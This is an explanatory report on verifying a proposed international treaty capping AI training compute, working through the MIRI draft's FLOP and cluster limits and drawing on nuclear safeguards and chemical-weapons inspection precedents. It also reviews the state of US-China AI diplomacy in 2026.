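# Information sharing and joint investigation of suspected violations of an international AI treaty

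## What would the treaty forbid, and what would a secret violation be?

Advocates of an international AI treaty want it to cap the computation that anyone may use to build an AI model and to give member states some way of checking on one another. No such treaty exists, but several groups have written proposals. All of the proposals face a problem familiar from arms control, which is that one government may suspect another of secretly doing what both have promised not to do. Who may then ask questions, what inspectors may look at and how sure they must be all depend on what the governments promised.

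### Training runs, FLOP and chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model text, images or practice problems, measures how far the output is from the target, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This whole computation is called a training run. Developers usually start with pre-training on a huge general dataset, followed by post-training, which consists of further runs that teach the model skills such as following instructions or working through hard problems. Using the finished model is called inference, which runs on the same kind of hardware but does not change the parameters.

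The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and large runs take 10^24 FLOP or more. Total FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures its speed. The work runs on AI chips, which are processors that do many of these operations in parallel. Computing power is commonly expressed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, whichever chips supply it. Developers wire many chips together into a cluster, usually inside a data centre.

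Most drafts regulate computing power, or compute, because it is the physical ingredient of AI progress. The other ingredients, data and algorithms, are information, which a state can copy onto a drive and hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that limits on compute are practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier development needs thousands of them, and they come from a concentrated supply chain. The paper concedes that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. Better algorithms and data also keep raising what a training run of a given size can achieve, so a limit that looks cautious at signing becomes less cautious every year unless the parties revise it.

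### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their example agreement, the MIRI draft, has two versions. The web text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the paper followed in November. The two versions have the same main training limits but differ on some other rules, including who sits on the executive council, the group of states that decides on inspections.

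Parties to the agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The web text also limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, and counts as post-training any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. Without this limit, a state could keep improving a powerful old model in steps that each stayed just under 10^24 FLOP. The limit makes this harder but doesn't fully prevent it, because Article IV has no rule on whether several post-training runs on one model are added together.

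Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly 5 × 10^24. Training either model would have broken the ban. Anyone can download both models, so the limit is well below what the leading companies could already do in 2025.

The treaty would also require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared site, meaning a data centre that the state has reported and that the inspectorate, the treaty's own technical staff, can monitor and visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find, count and move all such clusters. Chips would belong to the same cluster if they share a location, if fast links join them (more than 25 gigabits per second in total), or if they work together on a job over any network,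 so a developer could not avoid the rule by spreading 100 chips over ten connected buildings. Operations on lower-precision numbers would count in full, so developers could not use them to reduce the FLOP count.

The drafters describe these numbers as guesses and allow for changes. The head of the inspectorate could alter a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council could also authorise exceptions, for instance for self-driving cars or medical technology, and some of those could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Anyone investigating a run over the threshold would therefore have to check whether it was authorised before calling it a violation.

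Leaders of AI companies have recently proposed audits or limits on AI's abilities, whereas MIRI proposes a ceiling on computation. The leaders' proposals are for national law or shared limits among developers, not treaty texts. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that the US Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators placed inside laboratories, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. He also suggested that government should have the power to block training. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and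 technology council, replied that start-ups, unlike giants, could not afford to comply with Amodei's plan.

If a treaty instead set rules on evaluators' access or models' capabilities, an investigator would need to know whether the evaluators got proper access, or how capable the model really is. Counting chips answers neither question. A FLOP ceiling is crude, but whether someone has breached it is a question about quantities.

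### Three suspicions

If one party believes another is cheating on limits like MIRI's, that belief could take three forms, each of which calls for a different kind of investigation.

A suspected violation may concern an **undeclared site**. For example, satellite images or shipping records might suggest that a state keeps several hundred AI chips in a building it never reported. Once the 120 days have passed, keeping the chips there is itself a breach, whether they are training a large model, serving customers or sitting idle. Inspectors therefore only have to establish whether the site holds AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents, which they can do without reading any code.

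A suspected violation may concern a **forbidden run at a declared site**. In this case, everyone agrees on where the chips are but not on what they computed. Touring the building will not settle the dispute, because chips serving a permitted model look much like chips training a prohibited one. Inspectors need evidence about the workload over a period that may already have ended. This is the most intrusive of the inquiries, because the records that would clear the state also contain its companies' secrets.

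A suspected violation may also concern a **false or missing declaration**. A state might report a run as 8 × 10^23 FLOP when it was twice that, leave a run of 10^23 FLOP off its reports, or list fewer chips at a known site than the site holds. The two-tier ceiling makes it especially tempting to mislabel runs, because a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP is permissible, with approval, as pre-training but illegal as post-training. Investigators would mostly compare documents with each other and with measurements. Innocent explanations, such as an arithmetic slip or a company that misinformed its own government, are common enough that a sensible first step is a clarification request, which is a formal question with a deadline.

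The categories overlap in practice. An undeclared site always implies a missing declaration, and a state that hides a training run in a declared building will probably falsify the paperwork too. The categories are still worth separating, because evidence that settles one suspicion may not help with another. Inspectors could prove that a cluster exists without showing that it was used for a large training run, and a clean inventory at every declared site would not rule out an undeclared site nearby.

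Investigators would not have to show what a training run was for. Under Article II of the web text, unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A state would also be in breach if a private company on its territory did the training, because each party promises to prevent such runs as well as to abstain from them. Other governments would presumably react very differently to a state that cheated and to one that failed to notice a company's cheating, but both states would have violated the treaty.

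The MIRI draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms, the one prohibition that fits none of these categories. A small team can do this research without a large cluster, so there may be no site to inspect. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers for this prohibition.

### How long a forbidden run takes

Whether anyone could catch a secret run in progress depends on how long it lasts, and simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate:

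time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Ten thousand H100s perform 4 × 10^18 per second, so they would take 250,000 seconds, or just under three days, to reach 10^24.

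| Chips (H100) | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 10^24 FLOP (general ban) | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | about 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

These figures assume one uninterrupted run at constant efficiency, so they overstate what the largest clusters can do, because those clusters lose more time to faults and communication delays. Measuring in H100-equivalents already accounts for the greater speed of newer chips.

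The top row shows the reason for the 16-chip rule. Someone with the largest cluster that may lawfully go unmonitored would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The rule protects the lower thresholds much less, doing little more than slowing violators down. The same 16 chips would pass the approval line in under three weeks and reach the post-training ceiling in six months, so a group could commit two of the draft's violations without ever owning an illegal cluster.

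The formula can also be used to calculate how many chips a cheater needs to meet a given deadline. States have 120 days to complete their first inventory of chips. Finishing a training run of 10^24 FLOP in that time takes about 240 H100s, which would cost about $7.5 million at the drafters' 2025 price. A state that held back a cluster of that size could therefore complete a banned run before its first inventory was due.

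A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100s and eight years on 1,000, so finishing one quickly requires an enormous site. If a treaty set its ceiling that high, there would be few sites to watch, and they would be conspicuous. MIRI's ceiling is a hundred times lower for safety reasons, so a violation fits into a much smaller building.

For a declared site, the arithmetic gives only an upper bound on how much training could have taken place. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete a banned run every three days, but a state that suspects a violation would need to know how the operator divided that capacity between training and other work.

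### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

Governments have agreed to nothing like this. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, came closest during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet that announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not the technical term in the MIRI draft.) It was unclear what would count as an incident or what the two sides would tell each other. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry gave a matching account of the dialogue and the channel.

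A government would use an incident channel to warn the other side about an accident, such as an AI agent that has broken into foreign computers, rather than to investigate cheating. Neither the US nor China has accepted a limit on training, so neither can yet suspect the other of breaking one. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

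It is uncertain whether the November round took place. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. No report found up to 2 December describes a separate session of the dialogue. The two sides may have held one quietly, or the summit may have taken its place.

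Bessent also told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

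Other states have called for more. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement with 22 signatories, among them the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls on companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they deploy a model, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement is not binding, proposes only to explore verification, and contains no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to the Hindustan Times article *World leaders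 call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

Britain has since started its own effort. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the country's year leading the G20, the group of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI, to be signed at a summit in November 2027. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts that plan with Trump's dismissal of international guardrails. Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, though in Shenzhen he said "we have to watch it".

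## What have nuclear inspectors done when they suspected hidden work?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation linked to the United Nations, has the longest record of any international inspectorate in searching for secret work. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to build nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the IAEA's checks that it is keeping that promise. Safeguards track nuclear material rather than activities or safety procedures, as von Knebel notes in *Case Study*, a survey of the system that looks for lessons for AI standards. Limits on AI chips are similar in that inspectors would also track a scarce physical ingredient. Unlike the MIRI draft, which is a proposal, safeguards are already law.

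The Agency's staff, the Secretariat, inspect and report under a Director General. Only the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, can declare a state to be in non-compliance, the Agency's term for a breach. Findlay (2015) observes in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* that every non-compliance case has caused political controversy, because governments with different interests and allies make the final judgement.

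### Routine and special inspections

Each state signs its own safeguards agreement with the Agency. States without nuclear weapons follow a model text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). These states report the uranium and plutonium they hold, and inspectors check the reports against the states' records and the material itself.

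On a routine inspection, inspectors may see only the records and the "strategic points" that the state and the Agency have agreed on in advance. The Agency must also keep these inspections to the minimum necessary. An inspector who measures fuel in one building therefore has no routine right to inspect the building next door. Routine inspections can show that declared material is missing, but they are poorly suited to finding material the state never declared.

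Paragraph 73 allows a special inspection when routine visits cannot settle a doubt. The Agency may ask for one if it considers the state's information "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". This is a low bar because the Agency doesn't need evidence of a weapon, and no other government has to make an accusation, as it would for a challenge inspection.

Getting access is harder. Under paragraph 77, the Agency and the state must consult at once, and inspectors can visit extra places "in agreement with the State". If the state disagrees, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration, which could take months. Paragraph 18 allows the Board to act faster by deciding that an action is "essential and urgent" and calling on the state to take it without delay, even while a dispute is being settled. Nobody can force a state to comply, but defying the Board turns a technical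 disagreement into a political one.

Paragraph 19 then lets the Board report a state to the UN Security Council without proof that it has made, or tried to make, a weapon. The Board need only find that the Agency cannot confirm that the state has kept all its nuclear material out of weapons, so blocking inspectors for long enough can lead to a report. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and the state cannot take the finding to arbitration.

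The Agency has rarely used special inspections. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center lists only two attempts, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Romania's new government wanted to clear up secret plutonium experiments from the Ceausescu years and, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, requested the inspection itself. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, published in January 1992, reports about half a dozen special inspections in the previous twenty years. The higher number probably includes extra visits to declared sites, which also count as special inspections.

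### Iraq, 1991

Through the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it where it should have been. Iraq was also running a large secret programme to design a bomb and to enrich uranium (raise the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion). Some of this work went on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not visit. The Agency's annual inspections missed almost all of the programme, according to *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017). Von Knebel remarks that Iraq was in theory fully compliant by the standards of 1990.

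The programme was discovered because Iraq lost the Gulf War. As a condition of the ceasefire, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its weapons programmes, and gave the IAEA and a new UN commission the right to inspect any site. In June 1991, using US intelligence and information from a defector, inspectors searched for the huge magnets that Iraq used for enrichment. Soldiers kept them out of one army camp for days. At another site, the inspectors photographed trucks driving away with the magnets while guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in early July, and the Board found it in non-compliance that month. In September, inspectors found papers on bomb design in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi forces held them in the car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers.

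No state would accept inspection on these terms unless it had just lost a war, so the Iraqi case is weak evidence of what inspectors can uncover under a voluntary treaty. It is much stronger evidence of what routine inspection can miss, and Hans Blix, the Director General at the time, drew the same conclusion. In December 1991 he told the Board that the Agency should start using its special inspection power, the Los Angeles Times reported, and that it needed a new office to compile information from intelligence agencies and other sources. Within months, he had a case in which to try this approach.

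### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first report, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and anyone who wants it for a weapon must separate it from the fuel chemically.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in North Korea's plutonium separation plant and sent the samples to laboratories. Part of any plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has since built up shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples pointed to three occasions between 1989 and 1991, instead of the one North Korea had declared. The plutonium North Korea showed inspectors also did not match the waste supposedly left from producing it. The declaration was therefore false, though nobody could tell whether the missing plutonium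 amounted to grams or kilograms.

Besides the samples, information from the United States helped to expose the errors, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. American satellite images showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work and that North Korea had tried to disguise. Testing that waste could have shown how much plutonium was missing. North Korea had promised access but then barred inspectors from both sites, Time reported.

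In February 1993 Blix asked for a special inspection. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had no nuclear role. The Board looked at the satellite images in a closed meeting and gave North Korea a month to let the inspectors in. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council.

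The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, and in 1994 it made a deal with the United States that froze work at Yongbyon and put off the question of the two sites for years. The special inspection never took place, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. The inspectors had succeeded in catching a false declaration within months of their first visit, but they never learned how much plutonium North Korea had concealed.

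### The Additional Protocol

The cases of Iraq and North Korea convinced the Board that inspectors had to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. At the end of 1993, the Secretariat began a reform effort called Programme 93+2, described in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Some of the programme's measures fitted within the existing agreements. Others needed new legal authority, and in 1997 the Board approved a model text for it, the Additional Protocol. Signing is voluntary, and more than 120 states have signed.

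Besides its nuclear material, a state with a protocol must describe every building on each nuclear site, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make certain equipment, and its plans for the next ten years. The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", which lets them go anywhere on a nuclear site, usually with a day's notice. This closes the gap that Iraq had exploited at Tuwaitha. Inspectors may also visit the other places the state has listed, to resolve a question about its declaration.

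The protocol still limits where inspectors can go and what they can do there. At a place that the state has not declared, they may initially only take environmental samples, such as wipes of dust. If the samples do not resolve the question, they may look around and measure radiation. A state that cannot provide access must try to satisfy the Agency at a neighbouring place or by other means. If the Agency has found an inconsistency, it normally has to let the state explain it before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. States can also ask for managed access, which lets them protect commercial secrets, withhold information that could help others build a weapon, or meet safety and security rules, provided that the Agency can still do its job.

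These terms depend on the fact that handling uranium or plutonium releases microscopic particles, which settle on walls and in soil and can stay there for years. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle, so inspectors can learn a lot about what went on in a room by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth for a few minutes. They can do this without reading documents or examining machines, which makes it easier for a state to open a place it would rather keep private.

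### Syria, 2007–2026

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor, in the Syrian desert. The IAEA received no information about the building until April 2008, when the United States passed on intelligence that it had been a nearly finished reactor. By then, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. The Director General told the Board of the allegation on 2 June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010).

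Syria allowed one visit, later that month. The samples contained chemically processed particles of natural uranium. Syria suggested that the particles came from the Israeli missiles, which the Agency thought unlikely. Syria then refused a second visit and access to three other places that seemed connected with the building. The article from the Belfer Center argued for an immediate special inspection, but the Agency never requested one and instead kept asking for access and reporting the refusals.

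In May 2011 the Agency concluded from all the information it had that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024). On that basis, the Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. It also reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Hayden, speaking for the United States in *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting, Agenda Item 9(b)* (2020), complained that the Director General had repeated the same assessment for the ninth year in a row.

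The investigation began to make progress again in 2024, when inspectors took samples at three places linked to the reactor. The samples confirmed the presence of processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. On 17 July 2026 they declared nuclear material at a place that Syria had never reported, Nuclear Engineering International wrote. When inspectors went there in August, they had to "tear down walls" to reach it, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*.

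Inspectors found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal in Syria, most of it made into reactor fuel (Shafaq News, *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute*, 2026). They also identified the plant that had made the fuel (Al-Monitor, 2026). The IAEA said it was "able to establish" that the old government had failed to report material and facilities (Liechtenstein, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). Its Board unanimously closed the investigation on 9 September (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe*), though workers are still digging the remains of the reactor out from under concrete.

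The 2011 finding has therefore held up. The Board was right to think that one visit, dust samples and a good deal of intelligence from other governments were enough to support it. But it took fifteen years and a revolution for the finding to go from "very likely" to certain.

### Iran, since 2002

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors visited Natanz the following February. They also asked to take samples at a workshop in Tehran, but Iran made them wait for months while it renovated the rooms. Samples from Natanz and the workshop still contained particles of enriched uranium, which Iran had said it had never produced.

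Iran said the particles had come from abroad on second-hand equipment. The Agency later found this was probably true of much of the highly enriched material, which matched equipment from Pakistan. A particle is good evidence that a certain kind of uranium has been in a room or on a machine, but it may not show who made the uranium or where. Iran had nonetheless hidden a great deal, and in 2005 the Board found it in non-compliance. Between 2006 and 2010, the Security Council passed several resolutions requiring Iran to cooperate with the investigation and stop enriching uranium. Iran did not comply with most of their provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

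Iran did open some places to inspectors, but a former head of IAEA safeguards, writing for the Washington Institute, describes visits for which the two sides negotiated the timing, sites and equipment beforehand. The Agency did not use satellite positioning because it wanted to avoid an atmosphere of mistrust, so inspectors could not be sure that their hosts had taken them to the right place. Iran then presented the absence of findings as evidence that it had done nothing wrong. Such a visit is arguably worse than a refusal, because a refusal at least leaves the question open.

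Other governments supplied much of the later evidence. From 2005 they gave the Agency documents that appeared to describe work on a warhead, and in 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear papers from a Tehran warehouse. The Agency then sought access to several undeclared sites. Iran kept inspectors out of two of them for months in 2020. The inspectors eventually found processed uranium at both, as they had at a third site in 2019, and Iran never gave an explanation the Agency found credible. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions.

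Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since. Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution* reports that a deal struck in Cairo that September to resume inspections stalled after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions. In November 2025 the Board called for full access, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that a second war began on 28 February 2026, and that in September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

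When the Agency last had a firm estimate of Iran's uranium, on 13 June 2025, Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons with further enrichment. Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where it all is. Iran had also announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attack, and inspectors were due to see it on the 13th. They still don't know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

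In November 2026 the Agency proposed that inspectors return gradually. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi answered on 15 November that they would stay out until Iran's conditions were met and the war was over for good. He also suggested that the real purpose of inspecting the bombed sites was probably to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Whether or not he believes this, a government that had to tell inspectors where every large data centre was might well worry that the information would help someone bomb them.

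The Agency says in its latest report that it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. This is close to the finding that paragraph 19 requires. As Libnanews points out, it means the Agency could not verify the material, and is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. Iran says it is still meeting its obligations.

### What carries over to chips and software

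Information from outside the inspection system started three of these four investigations and helped with the fourth. It came from a defector, an exile group, satellites and foreign intelligence services, any of which could equally expose a hidden data centre. An inspectorate that could act only on what it found during its own visits would probably have missed Iraq's programme, Syria's reactor and Natanz. But these cases can't show how often outsiders notice secret programmes, because a programme that nobody leaked or photographed would not be among them.

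The rule about buildings carries over to an AI treaty almost unchanged. Inspectors at a declared data centre would need access to the whole campus, since a state could otherwise put the forbidden work next door, as Iraq did. The power to report a refusal also carries over. North Korea, Syria and Iran all kept inspectors out, and each time the Board could act without knowing what was inside. An AI treaty could copy paragraph 19 and let its executive council make a finding whenever inspectors could not rule out a banned training run. But the nuclear cases also show that such a finding may achieve little. North Korea and Syria both held out for years, and Iran is still doing so.

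AI training leaves no equivalent of the dust. An ordinary AI chip keeps no lasting record of the models it has trained, and its working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A training run produces files, including the model itself, but the owner can copy them to another country and wipe the originals. If inspectors reached a suspected site while the chips were still there, they could count them, much as they weighed the uranium in Syria. If the chips were gone, inspectors might find a room with a lot of electrical and cooling equipment, which would be suspicious but could also have several lawful uses.

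The lack of physical evidence that the operator cannot alter matters most for a forbidden run at a declared site. North Korea's case is the closest nuclear parallel, because everyone knew where the plant was and the dispute was about how often it had operated. The americium settled the dispute, and North Korea could not have altered the rate of decay. For a data centre, the comparable evidence would be logs and accounts that the operator writes and can later change. An AI treaty would therefore have to require chips or monitoring equipment to create records during the run that the operator cannot change afterwards.

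The use of documents as evidence is a more hopeful precedent for AI inspections. Documents revealed Iraq's bomb design work and led inspectors to undeclared sites in Iran. Large AI projects also produce plans, messages and invoices, and employ people who remember what they did. But this evidence is easier to forge than an isotope ratio, and inspectors would usually need an insider or an intelligence service to obtain it.

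Nuclear inspectors could also arrive late and still find evidence. They were still finding uranium in Syria seventeen years after the bombing. But ten thousand H100s can finish a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, and a few weeks later there may be no evidence of it left on the site.

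## What do the chemical, biological and nuclear-test treaties allow when cheating is suspected?

Under nuclear safeguards, the inspectors decide when to ask for a special inspection. Three other arms control treaties leave that decision to governments. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of almost any place in another member's territory. Members of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, would have to vote for each inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

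### The right to inspect anywhere

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, routinely inspects the sites that members declare. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, work under a Director-General. An Executive Council of 41 member states oversees the Secretariat, and the full membership meets as the Conference of the States Parties.

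The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the rules for a suspected breach. The mildest step is for a member to request clarification, either directly or through the council. The suspected member has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the requesting member can ask for more, and the council can have experts examine the available information. A member that is still dissatisfied can ask for a special session of the council or of the whole Conference.

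Russia has shown that asking for answers achieves little when a government denies everything. In October 2021, 45 OPCW members asked Russia about the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia responded two days later with 235 pages of letters, news articles and parliamentary questions, and with its own questions for Germany, France and Sweden (Meier and Kelle, 2021). The Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* reports that part of the exchange was about who had handled a water bottle.

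Navalny died in a Russian prison colony in 2024. Five European states later concluded that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin, and sent Russia a joint request on 5 March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). Russia replied within eight days. TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results* reports the Russian envoy's suggestion that someone in the West could have added the toxin to the samples. In October, Britain was still telling the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia had "highly likely" used the poison, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

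Private consultations may work better. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* quotes John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, as saying that the United States had made "effective use" of them. Other governments had invited American officials for several visits. He did not say what the visits had settled, but a government with an innocent explanation has good reason to offer it in private.

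Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. It sends the request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time, and must include the information behind its suspicion. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members (31 of 41) decide within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

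The accused state may not refuse a challenge inspection. It has the right to managed access, and it can propose a different boundary for the area that inspectors will search. Greengarden (2020) explains in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the state's boundary stands if the two sides cannot agree. A state might therefore propose a very large area, so that inspectors have to look for one suspicious building among dozens. While the two sides negotiate, the state must record every vehicle that leaves the site. At a data centre, this record could reveal trucks carrying away chips, but not files sent over a network.

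Inspectors then report the facts and say how well the inspected state cooperated. The council considers whether that state broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, the council considers whether to charge it for some of the cost.

Members disagree about whether the accuser must seek clarification before requesting a challenge inspection, with China, Iran and Russia arguing that it must. The treaty says that members "should, whenever possible" clear up doubts among themselves, but adds that this does not affect the right to a challenge inspection. The European Union has pointed out that an earlier draft said "shall", so the negotiators seem to have weakened the duty on purpose.

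### Why nobody has asked for one

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025. No member had requested the Convention's other formal inquiry, an investigation of alleged use, either. No member appears to have requested either one since then. Governments rarely explain why they have not accused someone, so most explanations for the lack of requests come from outside observers.

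A state that demands an inspection may fear retaliation, since it may soon have to admit inspectors to its own military bases or chemical plants. Greengarden suggests that several states could make the request together, so that no single one becomes the target, and expects the council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. That expectation seems optimistic. Blocking a retaliatory request takes the same 31 votes as blocking an honest one, so a country with about a dozen allies on the council could probably still force a retaliatory inspection.

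Requesting an inspection may also expose intelligence sources, because the accuser has to say why it is suspicious. In 2000 the United States claimed that Iran had several thousand tons of chemical weapons, but it never asked for an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an American weapons expert whom Greengarden cites, thought the country may have wanted to protect its sources. This explanation fits Iran better than Syria, where thousands of videos of attacks were already public. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France also showed little concern about revealing which site they suspected when they accused a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, of chemical weapons work and fired 76 missiles at it.

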